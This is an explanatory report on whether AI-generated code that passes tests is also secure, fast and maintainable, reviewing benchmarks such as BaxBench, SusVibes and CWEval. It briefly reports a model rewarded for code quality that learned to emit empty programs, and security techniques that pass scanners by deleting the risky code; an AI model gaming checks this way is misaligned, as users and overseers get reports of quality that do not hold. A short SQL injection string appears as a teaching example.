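# Correctness versus security, speed and maintainability in AI-generated code, and what prompts and sampling settings change

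## Correctness, the other qualities of code, and what a trade-off between them means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It has learned from enormous amounts of writing, including source code, so when a user describes a program in plain words, a likely continuation is the program itself. Such models now write a large share of new software, and developers judge the result mainly by running it against tests. Code that passes can still let unauthorized users read a database, run a thousand times slower than necessary, or be hard for other programmers to change. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether models' gains in correctness make those other qualities worse, and about how much the person writing the request can change the balance.

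### From prompt to program

The prompt is the text the user sends. Software splits it into tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. A common word like "return" may be one token, while an unusual variable name may be several. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A finished program takes hundreds or thousands of draws. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can produce a different program every time, and each of these programs is called a sample.

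Decoding settings are the rules of the draw. The best known is temperature, written T. If candidate i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the software picks the top one 67% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. At zero it always picks the top one. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) used zero so that others could repeat the results. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a literature review combined with a large experiment, used 0.2 for methods that call the model once and 0.8 for drawing several programs and keeping the best, which depends on variety.

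Changing the prompt changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, so a request for secure code can make a safe construction more likely than an unsafe one. Temperature sharpens or flattens the resulting probabilities without changing their ranking, and its formula has no term for security or speed.

### Why tests came first

Functional correctness means that the program does what the task specifies, as judged by running tests. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected one. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, keep these tests hidden so that a model cannot write code to fit them. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes every test. A program can pass and still be wrong if the tests miss its errors. Kadam recounts that when researchers made the test suite of HumanEval, a set of short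 Python tasks from 2021, 80 times larger, pass@k fell by up to 28.9%.

Tests are easy to run and produce a clear result, which largely explains why correctness came to dominate. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, reviewed 109 papers and found that researchers share a common measure for correctness, while studies of other qualities tend to use their own metrics and tools. Tests are also convenient in reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for good outputs, because a test suite can be used to assign rewards without human involvement. Signals for other qualities are less reliable. In one measurement that Kadam cites, the running time of the same program varied by 12% from one run to the next. A model that developers rewarded for code quality alone learned to produce empty programs and bare comments, since these contain very little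 to criticise.

By September 2026, the leading system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real repair tasks from software projects. When nearly every system passes, buyers can no longer use the pass rate to judge whose code is better.

### Four qualities and one bad function

Engineers had a vocabulary for the rest long before language models. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), an international standard better known by its number, ISO/IEC 25010, divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. Four matter most for generated code:

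- Functional correctness, a part of what the standard terms functional suitability, is the capability to give accurate results to the intended users. Tests check a sample of this.
- Performance efficiency (efficiency, for short) is the capability to work within set limits of time and throughput without wasting resources such as processor time and memory.
- Security covers access to data, which each person or program should have only to the proper degree, and defence against attack.
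- Maintainability is the capability of the product to let its maintainers change it effectively and efficiently.

The last three are non-functional qualities, meaning properties other than correct behaviour. Sun and colleagues point out that readability is not an ISO characteristic, although the practitioners they consulted placed it near the top, next to maintainability. Kadam classes readability as part of maintainability, which is sensible because people mostly read code in order to change it.

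This report covers security, speed and maintainability out of the remaining eight qualities partly because they are important, and partly because tools can measure them on a bare piece of code. Measuring usability or compatibility requires a whole system, and often users as well. The standard does not rank the qualities by importance. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), which adopts the international text unchanged, priorities depend on who uses the system, for what and where. The same text lists maintainability as significant for the people who maintain a product but not for its users, who may never notice that the code is badly structured.

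All of this fits into a few lines. Suppose the task is to take a database connection and a name, and return the set of email addresses that belong to users with that name. A model might write:

```python
def f(c, n):
    r = set()
    for x in c.execute("SELECT id FROM users").fetchall():
        q = f"SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '{n}'"
        for y in c.execute(q).fetchall():
            if x[0] == y[0]:
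                r.add(y[1])
    return r
```

If the tests build a table of three users and look up one who exists and one who does not, the function passes. But it pastes the name straight into a database command, so a caller who supplies `' OR '1'='1` as the name gets every address in the table. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate defective generated code with a web registration routine that has the same vulnerability.

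The function is also slow because it repeats the search once for every user. A table of 10,000 users requires 10,001 queries, and if the database has no index on names, those queries read a hundred million rows when one pass through the table would be enough. The code is hard to read because it uses single-letter names throughout and its outer loop has no purpose a reader could guess.

A static analyser, a tool that reports likely faults by reading code without running it, has a fair chance of catching the injection, because such tools check for commands assembled from variables. It would probably miss the pointless loop, but timing the function on a large table would reveal it. Analysers report rule violations, and a longer program has more places to violate a rule, so researchers often divide the count by the number of lines, a choice that can decide the result.

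Now compare a rewrite:

```python
def emails_for(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return {email for (email,) in conn.execute(query, (name,))}
```

It passes the same tests. The database treats the name as data and never as a command, one query does the work, and a colleague can follow it at a glance. Nobody had to give anything up. (The rewrite is even more correct, because a user named O'Brien crashes the first version, and neither test would reveal it.)

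### The frontier

A trade-off is a change that improves one quality of the code and worsens another, when both are measured on the same tasks. A chart can show when a trade-off is unavoidable. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of programs that work, and the vertical axis shows the percentage that are secure. Each point represents one way of producing code, which is a combination of model, prompt, settings and number of calls.

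In an invented example, 70% of the programs written from a plain prompt work and 40% are secure. A second prompt raises those figures to 80% and 55%, and a third gives 86% and 48%. Moving from the plain prompt to either of the others improves both qualities, but moving from the second to the third trades seven percentage points of security for six of correctness. If no available method beats either of those two on both measures, they lie on the frontier, the outer edge of what is possible, and the plain prompt lies inside it.

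Code inside the frontier can be changed in a way that improves both qualities. Once it is on the frontier, improving one makes the other worse, and only then is it fair to call the trade-off zero-sum. Some of these trade-offs have nothing to do with language models. Good password storage, for example, uses a deliberately slow calculation so that a thief who steals the file cannot test billions of guesses, and a faster version would be less secure. The bad function above, by contrast, was slow and insecure for no benefit.

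A stronger model moves the frontier outward, and allowing more calls may too. Researchers see only the best points that somebody has tried, not the true frontier. This makes it hard to establish that a trade-off is "zero-sum", but a single prompt that improves both qualities on the same tasks is enough to refute the claim.

There is some evidence that working programs can often be improved. *PreMaQ* (2026), a study of four locally run models on four benchmarks, compared correct solutions to the same task and found that they differed substantially in maintainability. Passing the tests therefore did not require the messier code. That code may still have been faster or more secure, which the comparison did not cover.

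A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so it sits at 0% working and 100% secure on the chart. A method that breaks programs can therefore seem to improve security. To avoid this, careful benchmarks measure the joint rate, the share of programs that are both correct and secure.

Sun and colleagues held workshops with 15 practitioners from seven organisations, including three of the researchers. The participants spent little time on whether qualities are zero-sum. They talked about which quality to favour under which constraint, such as security in a security-critical system, which means they wanted to choose a point on the chart.

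### Three claims that sound alike

"AI code is correct at the expense of quality" can mean three things, and evidence for one is of little use in judging the other two.

A trade-off may be a claim about models, that those with higher pass rates do worse on the other qualities. Sabra and colleagues, who work for Sonar, a company that sells a static analyser, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 4,442 Java tasks and reported no direct correlation between pass rate and quality. In their figures, the relationship depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest pass rate, 77%, and the most issues per passing task, 2.11. OpenCoder-8B, a small open model, had the lowest of both, 60% and 1.45. Per thousand lines of code the order reverses, with 19.5 issues for Claude Sonnet 4 and 32.5 for OpenCoder-8B, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about three times as much code. Across all five models,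 the higher the pass rate, the lower this density. The "per passing task" figure is also odd, because it can be reproduced only by dividing the issues in all the programs, including those that failed, by the estimated number of passes.

Newer and broader evidence goes against the claim. Across thirteen models current in October 2026, Kadam found that the pass rate on recent programming contests correlated at −0.96 with maintainability issues per thousand lines and at −0.97 with security issues per thousand lines, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Models that were more often correct also tended to write code with fewer issues of both kinds. Correctness had hardly any relation to efficiency (0.22 on a measure that counts processor instructions). The pass rate is still not a reliable guide for choosing a single model. Among the four models in *PreMaQ*, neither size nor correctness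 predicted which one wrote the most maintainable code.

A second meaning of "trade-off" is that, when one model answers many tasks, its correct programs are worse in other ways than its incorrect ones. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs from 73 models. Passing programs were longer on average, but they scored better on a maintainability index, and the analyser found fewer maintainability issues in them. The comparison pools all models and difficulty levels. Hard tasks produce both more failures and longer, messier code, so part of the passing programs' advantage may arise because they more often solve easier tasks.

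Their breakdown by model gives more direct evidence on whether a model's working code is worse in other ways, which matters most to someone who draws many samples and keeps those that pass. On hard tasks, for seven of ten representative models, the passing programs averaged fewer findings from Pylint, a Python style and error checker, than the model's output as a whole. For the other three they averaged more, with the largest difference for Mistral-Large, at 10.2 findings against 8.0. Its passing programs were also longer, at 32 lines against 26. Failed programs are sometimes short because they are unfinished, which leaves less code for Pylint to flag. The evidence is thin, but it does not support the idea that working code is generally worse.

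The remaining claim is that telling a model to improve one quality makes another worse. Only this claim bears directly on tuning by prompt, because it concerns changing the prompt while the model and the tasks stay the same. A correlation between models may help in choosing a model, but it cannot be used to predict the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt.

A trade-off can occur with one model and not with another. When Kadam added a general instruction to write good code, the efficiency score of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, fell by 9.2 points on a measure based on instruction count, more than chance would explain. Its pass rate on an extended version of HumanEval rose slightly, by 1.9 points. Claude Opus 5.5's efficiency score rose by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

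How often improving one quality harms another is harder to say, because few researchers have looked. Of the 628 studies in the review, only 70 measured any non-functional quality besides the one they set out to improve. More is known about correctness. Among 561 reported cases in which a technique (prompting, but also retraining, tool feedback and others) improved its target quality, correctness also rose in 257, did not clearly change in 51, fell in 27, gave mixed results in 65 and went unreported in 161. These counts ignore the size of the effects and probably make the techniques look better than they are, since failures are seldom published. Still, cases where both qualities improved outnumber those where correctness fell by more than nine to one, which would be surprising if most generated code already lay on the frontier.

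## Measuring correctness and another quality on the same program

A security technique can look successful because it breaks programs. Measuring correctness and security on the same output reveals this, but for years most researchers tested them on separate sets of tasks.

### Counting programs that work

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to draw k programs for each task and see whether any of them passes, but the answer then swings with luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a steadier method that has become standard. They drew a larger number n of programs per task (200 in their case), counted the c that passed every test, and computed the chance that a random handful of k contains at least one of those:

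pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices in which every program fails. A benchmark averages the result over its tasks. When k = 1, the formula reduces to c ÷ n, the share of programs that pass.

The shortcut of taking that share, p, and computing 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an answer that is too low on average. It treats each program as if it were put back before the next is drawn, so the same failure can come up twice. With three good programs out of ten and k = 3, the shortcut gives 0.66 and the formula gives 0.71.

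For k above 1, pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct program. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of k samples. One of their models solved 77.5% of the HumanEval tasks when they used the tests to pick from 100 samples, but 44.5% when they picked the program with the highest average token log-probability.

### Adding a second property

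The pass@k formula also gives the joint rate if c counts only the programs that pass the functional tests and are secure. The result is the chance that k samples include at least one such program. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure as secure-pass@k, and *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls it func-sec@k.

Two other figures often stand in for it. The secure rate divides the number of secure programs by the number of all programs, working or not. Conditional security divides the number of programs that are both correct and secure by the number of correct ones, so it gives the chance that a program is secure once we know that it works. At k = 1 the figures fit together simply:

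joint rate = pass rate × conditional security

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task, and ten more after somebody adds an intervention meant to make the code secure. Sorting the programs into four states, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, do with real ones, gives this invented result:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
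| Working and secure | 3 | 3 |
| Working but insecure | 3 | 1 |
| Broken but secure | 2 | 5 |
| Broken and insecure | 2 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Secure rate | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Conditional security | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Joint rate, k = 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Joint rate, k = 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The secure rate and conditional security both rise, while the joint rate stays at 0.3. The intervention may not have repaired anything, because the figures are also consistent with two of the insecure working programs having stopped working. At k = 3, the joint rate is 1 − C(7, 3) ÷ C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71, both before and after the intervention. That rate is useful only to a user who can tell which of the three programs is both working and secure, and functional tests alone will not show that.

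However, the joint rate is not enough to judge whether the intervention was worthwhile. People usually notice a broken program when they run it, but a working program with a security flaw goes into use, and the share of programs that work but are insecure falls from three in ten to one in ten. A user who keeps the first program that passes the functional tests would need 2.5 draws on average instead of 1.7, but that program would be secure three times out of four instead of half the time. A user who can also test for security gains nothing, because programs that are both correct and secure are as rare as before.

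### Four security techniques under a joint check

Something close to this happened with SVEN, a 2023 method that trains a short sequence of vectors to put before the prompt and steer the model towards secure code. Fu and colleagues applied it to CodeGen-2.7B, a small model of the time. By the measure SVEN's developers had used, 71.91% of the output was secure, about 18 points more than without SVEN. The joint rate was 29.14%, only about 3 points higher than without SVEN, and the pass rate fell by about 7 points.

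Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, ran the same kind of check on four techniques:

- SVEN.
- SafeCoder, which retrains the model on secure and vulnerable examples.
- CodeGuard+, their name for Fu and colleagues' own technique, which steers the choice of tokens towards secure constructions and adds security wording to the prompt.
- PromSec, which scans the program, repairs it with a separate neural network, makes the language model turn the repaired code into a new prompt, and repeats this until the scanner finds nothing.

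The researchers applied all four techniques to five small open models. They applied only PromSec to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, because the other three techniques need access to a model's weights or decoding. The tasks were the 1,140 in BigCodeBench, a Python benchmark with tests, and 1,201 from SecCodePLT, a security benchmark that had no functional tests, so the researchers generated some with another model. They ran three static analysers on every program and combined the results. The joint rate gives no credit to a program that fails even one test, so they added a softer score called SAFE. It is zero for an insecure program and (e^p − 1) ÷ (e − 1) for a secure one, where p is the share of tests passed. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38.

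Most of the techniques made the code look more secure and work less often. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, an earlier version of the paper, reported these figures for OpenAI's two models on BigCodeBench (the conditional row follows from the two above it):

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | with PromSec | GPT-4o | with PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
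| Secure according to Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Pass rate | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Joint rate | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |
| Conditional security | 63% | 77% | 62% | 77% |

GPT-4o's results are close to the invented example. Its conditional security rises by 15 points, its pass rate falls by 14, and its joint rate drops by a small amount that could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo's joint rate clearly falls. PromSec cut the joint rate by more than half on two of the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. CodeGuard+ raised it on CodeLlama and Mistral, but had an advantage because the researchers chose its constraints from the weaknesses that scanners had found in the plain model's code.

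Many of the losses in correctness brought no gain in security. Dai and colleagues found that, in most pairings of model and technique, between 20% and 60% of the BigCodeBench programs that had been both correct and secure stayed secure but stopped working. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation, because a fresh sample can fail where an earlier one passed.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found that 37 to 60% of the outputs rated secure did not work. They also read the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had gone from working but insecure to secure but broken. In 92% of PromSec's 63 cases and 75% of SVEN's 69, the vulnerable code had simply been removed. When one task asked for a function that fills a directory with text files, DeepSeek-Coder with CodeGuard+ returned little more than the imports and the function's opening line.

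Deleting the risky code is a fault in these techniques, which date from 2023 and 2024, and security doesn't require it. Peng and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each of their 119 tasks that passes both the functional and the security tests, so each of those tasks can be solved correctly and securely. The SecCodePLT results are also weak evidence for a trade-off, because GPT-4o solved only 8.7% of the tasks even without PromSec, so correctness had little room to fall.

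### Analysers and attacks

All of these rates depend on the method used to judge whether a program is secure. Static analysers are the most common choice because they take few resources and don't need to run the program, but their results differ widely. In Dai and colleagues' study, CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, rated nearly 100% of the code secure, including code from the unmodified models. The rates from Bearer and Bandit were about 25 percentage points lower for most models. Dai and colleagues also checked a sample by hand and found 21 vulnerable programs, of which CodeQL detected two, Bandit three and Bearer nine.

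Language models made the opposite mistake. Llama 3.3 70B reported a vulnerability in every program in the sample, including the 21 that had none, and Qwen2.5-72B reported one in 18 of those 21.

Analysers miss faults because they look for patterns in the text of a program, and programmers can write the same fault in many ways. Peng and colleagues give the example of a CodeQL rule meant to catch programs that check a web address carelessly before redirecting a visitor to it. The rule looks for a few specific Python operations, so it misses two slightly different versions of the mistake and flags a safe version. Analysers can also miss faults when they are given only part of a program. When Peng and colleagues reran the analyser from CyberSecEval, an older benchmark, on the benchmark's own vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562 of 1,916, mostly because it handled incomplete snippets poorly.

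The alternative is to test security by attacking the program. The security tests in CWEval, Peng and colleagues' benchmark, check whether hostile input makes the program hang, whether the program reads memory it should not, and whether a caller can tamper with a database. They run on the same program as the functional tests. Each task also has a reference solution that works but is insecure, which shows that the tests can distinguish correctness from security. BaxBench runs exploits written by experts against whole web back ends.

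A successful attack is strong evidence of a security hole, but a failed one shows only that the program withstood that attack. Liang and colleagues divided their security tests by type of attack, made some visible during generation and kept the rest hidden. In every set-up they compared, some programs passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Joint rates based on tests are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, but under them a program doesn't count as secure just because it avoids a pattern that an analyser can detect.

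### Timing a program

Measuring speed by timing a program is simple, but identical runs take different times because other work on the same machine competes for the processor and memory. The 12% variation that Kadam cites comes from *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025), which introduces WEDGE, a tool that generates inputs on which code runs slowly. In the same measurements, the number of processor instructions varied by only 0.03%.

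A single pair of timings therefore cannot establish a 5% speed-up. If the noise is independent from one run to the next, averaging divides it by the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred runs reduce 12% to 1.2%. Matching the steadiness of the instruction count would take 160,000 runs.

Instruction counts leave out the time a program spends waiting for a disk, a network or another machine. They also count every instruction equally, though one that must fetch data from main memory can take a hundred times as long as a simple addition. If the slow email function queried a database on another computer, an instruction count would make its 10,001 queries look much faster than they are. A result is most convincing when clock time and instruction count agree.

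Weak test inputs can also hide inefficient code. A needless loop over three users, for example, adds no measurable running time. Kadam describes a study that reran 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks 30 times each. Under the benchmarks' own tests, only 6.11% of the solutions presented as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions. Researchers using such a benchmark could hardly detect a prompt that made code faster, and might wrongly conclude that prompting has no effect. Measured speed-ups can be unreliable in large projects too. In GSO, a benchmark built from real repositories, the official speed-ups met the benchmark's own validity rules in every replay on four types of machine for only 39 of 102 tasks.

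### Judging maintainability

No test can show that code is maintainable, because that depends on how much effort future changes will take. Researchers use proxies instead, most commonly the number of issues a static analyser reports. This count is easy to obtain and repeatable, but it favours code that suits the tool's particular rules. The maintainability index, an older formula based on length and complexity, can mislead just as easily. Kadam mentions effectively empty output that earned a perfect score on it.

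Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard code is to follow. It adds points for each break in a program's straight flow, and more points when the breaks are nested. In the bad email function, the outer loop adds one point, the inner loop two and the condition inside it three, for a total of six. Without the outer loop and the condition it makes necessary, the total would be one. Giving every variable a sensible name would not change the score, though it might help a reader more than removing the loop would.

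The measure has some support. Kadam cites an analysis of about 24,000 human ratings in which the measure correlated with how long people took to understand code and how hard they said it was. Results were mixed for whether they understood it correctly. But in a comparison of 787,562 pairs of functions, one human-written and one AI-written, complexity measures added little once the researchers controlled for length.

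Model judges can take names and comments into account, but their scores can be nearly useless. In one test that Kadam reports, their readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another study, superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments changed every judge's scores. Human ratings come closest to what people mean by maintainable, but they are expensive, and raters disagree.

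Whatever tool they use, researchers still have to choose whether to score all programs or only those that work. If they score all of them, broken fragments can look clean. If they score only the programs that pass, a technique that breaks the solutions to hard tasks improves the average without improving any program, because mostly short, tidy solutions to easy tasks remain. Kadam recommends publishing both figures.

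### One protocol for many techniques

The experiment in Kadam's paper is the broadest attempt so far to measure all of these qualities under the same conditions. The main part uses four models: Claude Opus 5.5, the open gpt-oss-120b, and two versions of Google's open Gemma 4. An extended part adds nine more, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, for a total of thirteen. Kadam compares a plain single call with ten techniques:

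- adding an instruction that names the desired quality
- planning the program before writing it
- feeding a static analyser's findings back to the model
- letting the model criticise and revise its own code
- adding a second model call that acts as a reviewer
- supplying passages from style guides and examples of secure code
- drawing several programs and keeping the best (best-of-n)
- retraining the model in three different ways, on the two Gemma models only

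Each technique gets a budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls, and a reviewer's call counts like any other. Techniques that need only one call use the rest of their budget for extra samples, which the best-of-n ranker sorts. This way, no technique can score higher merely by using more calls. The ranker has access to the examples in the prompt but never the hidden tests. To guard against contamination, the main measure of correctness uses programming contests held after 1 July 2026, later than any of the models' training data. Kadam ran every configuration three times, for a total of 13.69 million requests and about $70,000 in fees.

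Scoring uses four methods: static analysis, execution in a sandbox, a model judge with a correction for length, and human ratings of a sample of 440 programs. Efficiency is measured mainly by instruction counts, and security mainly by CWEval and BaxBench, which report how often programs are both correct and secure.

Kadam scores every output, but reports most qualities on benchmarks built for them. A fall in correctness and a fall in maintainability issues may therefore come from different tasks. The maintainability figures also include programs that do not work, whereas the security and efficiency scores give a failing program no credit. The main maintainability tasks state a quality requirement in the prompt, even for the plain single call. The quality instruction therefore adds to a prompt that already asks for something similar, which could make its effect look smaller than it would on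 an ordinary request.

With CWEval's 119 tasks, the margin of error on a difference between techniques is 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model, so the benchmark could easily miss a real but modest change in the joint rate.

The paper has one author, Kadam, whose employer, Cerby, funded the work. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies for the literature review and extracted their results, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A second person agreed with the model on 91% of the titles and abstracts in a sample, but on only 79% of the judgements about whether a technique had raised or lowered a quality. The review's totals are therefore approximate. It counts 257 cases in which correctness rose along with the target quality, but Kadam estimates that the number could be anywhere from 136 to 340.

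The same Claude model also wrote some of the code under test and was the main judge of maintainability. Kadam added a judge from another vendor, GPT-6.1 Sol, whose scores correlated with Claude's at 0.72. Kadam rated the sample for human rating first, without knowing which model or technique had produced each program. One colleague, an engineer, then rated most of the sample, and three other colleagues rated part of it. Agreement between the two main raters was moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

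A bias towards one vendor's style would matter most in comparisons between models, because it would affect two prompts given to the same model about equally. A bias towards particular tools is harder to dismiss. SonarQube, which supplies the issue counts, also imports reports from the analysers used in the feedback loop and the best-of-n ranker, so those two techniques have an advantage on issue counts that they do not have on cognitive complexity, the judges' scores or the security tests.

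## What models write when the prompt asks only for working code

Current models usually produce a working program when a user asks for one. But on security benchmarks, roughly half of those working programs, and often more, contain a security weakness that was likely to arise in the task. Much of the evidence comes from BaxBench, where a model writes a whole web back end, and SusVibes, where it adds a feature to an existing project. Both test each program for correctness and security.

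### BaxBench: a back end from scratch

A back end is the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests, including requests from strangers. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes 28 back ends, among them a calculator, a message board and a store for credit card numbers. It combines each one with 14 frameworks (ready-made code for building web applications) in six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. The basic prompt specifies the requests the application must accept and the replies it must give, with no reminder about security.

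The researchers start the finished program in an isolated container, send it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and then attack it. Security experts wrote the attacks and added more after studying solutions by GPT-4o and by people. Some attacks use only the public interface, for example by requesting a file outside the permitted folder. Others search the database afterwards for unprotected passwords. A program counts towards the joint rate only if it passes every functional test and no attack succeeds.

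The calculator shows how working code can be insecure. The user sends a sum as text, and in most languages the easiest solution is to pass that text to a built-in function that runs it as code. This gives the right answers but lets anyone run their own code on the server. A safe version has to check the text first. Working calculators that withstood the attacks were 15.1% longer, in tokens, than those that did not. Across all applications, the secure versions were only 5.9% longer on average.

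In the original test, in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest pass rate of 11 models, at about 60%. The highest rate for programs that both worked and withstood the attacks was 35%, from o3-mini, with o1 six points behind. Attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs. With less popular frameworks, fewer programs worked, and a larger share of those that did were open to attack.

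A more precise description of the application raised both the pass rate and the joint rate (the share of programs that were both correct and secure), even though it contained no security advice. When Vero and colleagues replaced a plain-text description with a formal specification, GPT-4o's pass rate rose by 9.6 points and its joint rate by 1.9, so about four in five of the additional working programs were insecure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates rose by 5.8 and 3.9 points, so about a third of its additional working programs were insecure.

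### SusVibes: features that people once got wrong

SusVibes is closer to how many developers now use these systems. An agent, which is a model that can read files, run commands and revise its own work, receives a feature request for a large open-source project and has to find its own way around. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built 186 such tasks out of real mistakes:

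1. They looked for a recorded change that fixed a known vulnerability in a Python project and also changed its tests.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix and deleted the code of the vulnerable feature.
3. They had a model write a request for the missing feature that doesn't mention security.
4. They gave the project and the request to an agent, then ran two hidden sets of tests on the result, one for the feature itself and one for the old vulnerability.

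A task qualified only if the project failed both the functional and the security tests without the feature, passed only the functional tests with the old vulnerable code, and passed both with the repaired code. Every task therefore has a solution that works and is secure, and the vulnerable code people originally wrote would score 100% for correctness and 0% for security. A low score on SusVibes is therefore no evidence that models write less secure code than people do. It also doesn't estimate how often ordinary generated code is vulnerable, because the researchers selected features where someone had already introduced a vulnerability.

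The projects average 236,000 lines, and the reference solutions change 175 of them. Most tasks test for only one type of weakness, so a solution with a different one would still count as secure.

In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a version that returned immediately if the account had no usable password. That works, but an attacker can time the replies to find out which usernames exist. The secure version is slower because it runs a dummy check in these cases, so that every reply takes about the same time.

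Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, describes a task from the compiler for the programming language Vyper. The vulnerable code stored an array's new length before copying the data, which defeated the checks against reading or writing past the end of the array. The fix copies the data first, and the functional tests pass with either order.

Zhao and colleagues paired four models from 2025 with three agent programs. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent had the highest pass rate, 57.0%, but its joint rate, the share of tasks with a solution that was both working and secure, was only 11.8%. About four out of five of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable. No pair had a joint rate above 12.9%. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, gives 61% and 10.5% for the same pair on an earlier version of the benchmark. Zhao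 and colleagues have since checked the security tests by hand, rewritten some and dropped 14 tasks, because a test that accepts only one implementation can fail secure code.

The feature request did not mention security, but the agents' general instructions included a light reminder to consider it, so these scores are not quite a baseline for prompts that ask only for working code.

### Current agents on the same tasks

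Endor Labs runs the older 200-task version on commercial agents, also with an instruction to follow security best practices. It leaves out tasks whose tests require details that nobody could be expected to guess, and its percentages imply that 179 remain. The first three rows below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and cover tests from February to April 2026. The next three are scores that Haynes published in September. The last is from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published in November. The two columns on the right are calculated from the others.

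| Agent program and model | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 73.7% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 42% |
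| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 57% |

The share of tasks solved both correctly and securely has more than quadrupled since Claude Sonnet 4. The share that yields working but vulnerable code has changed much less, from 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 49.8% for Fable 5.1, because the newer model also solves many tasks that the older one failed. Kadam also ran current agents on SusVibes and found working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. A developer who merges whatever passes the functional tests still faces a similar risk per request.

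Contamination makes the newest scores hard to interpret. The real fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs gives no credit for a solution if it finds that the agent copied the known fix or recalled it from training, and this can change the ranking. According to Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Opus 5 would have a joint rate of 46.4% if recalled solutions counted, ahead of Fable 5.1's 41.3%. Without them Opus 5 falls to 32.4% and Fable 5.1 to 37.4%. (In a separate article, Compagna (2026) puts Fable 5.1 at 36.9%, a difference of one task.)

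Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions, equal to 35% of the scored tasks. That is more than enough to explain why the model's pass rate is 22 points below Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.2 might have solved some of those tasks securely without remembering the answer, so its 36.9% pass rate probably underestimates its ability. The 57% in the last column covers only the remaining tasks, which may not be typical.

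### Knowing the defence and leaving it out

Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report got a similar result in July 2026. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, funded the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Kabanov tested two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks, using SusVibes and the short snippets of CyberSecEval. Between 83% and 95% of the answers were correct, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. Only 24% to 36% were both correct and free of the flaw the task was designed to expose.

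Endor Labs' scores for the same four models in Cursor are lower, with pass rates of 73% to 85% and joint rates of 15% to 24%. Some of the difference may be because the snippets are easier than work on a large project and because Endor Labs doesn't count recalled solutions.

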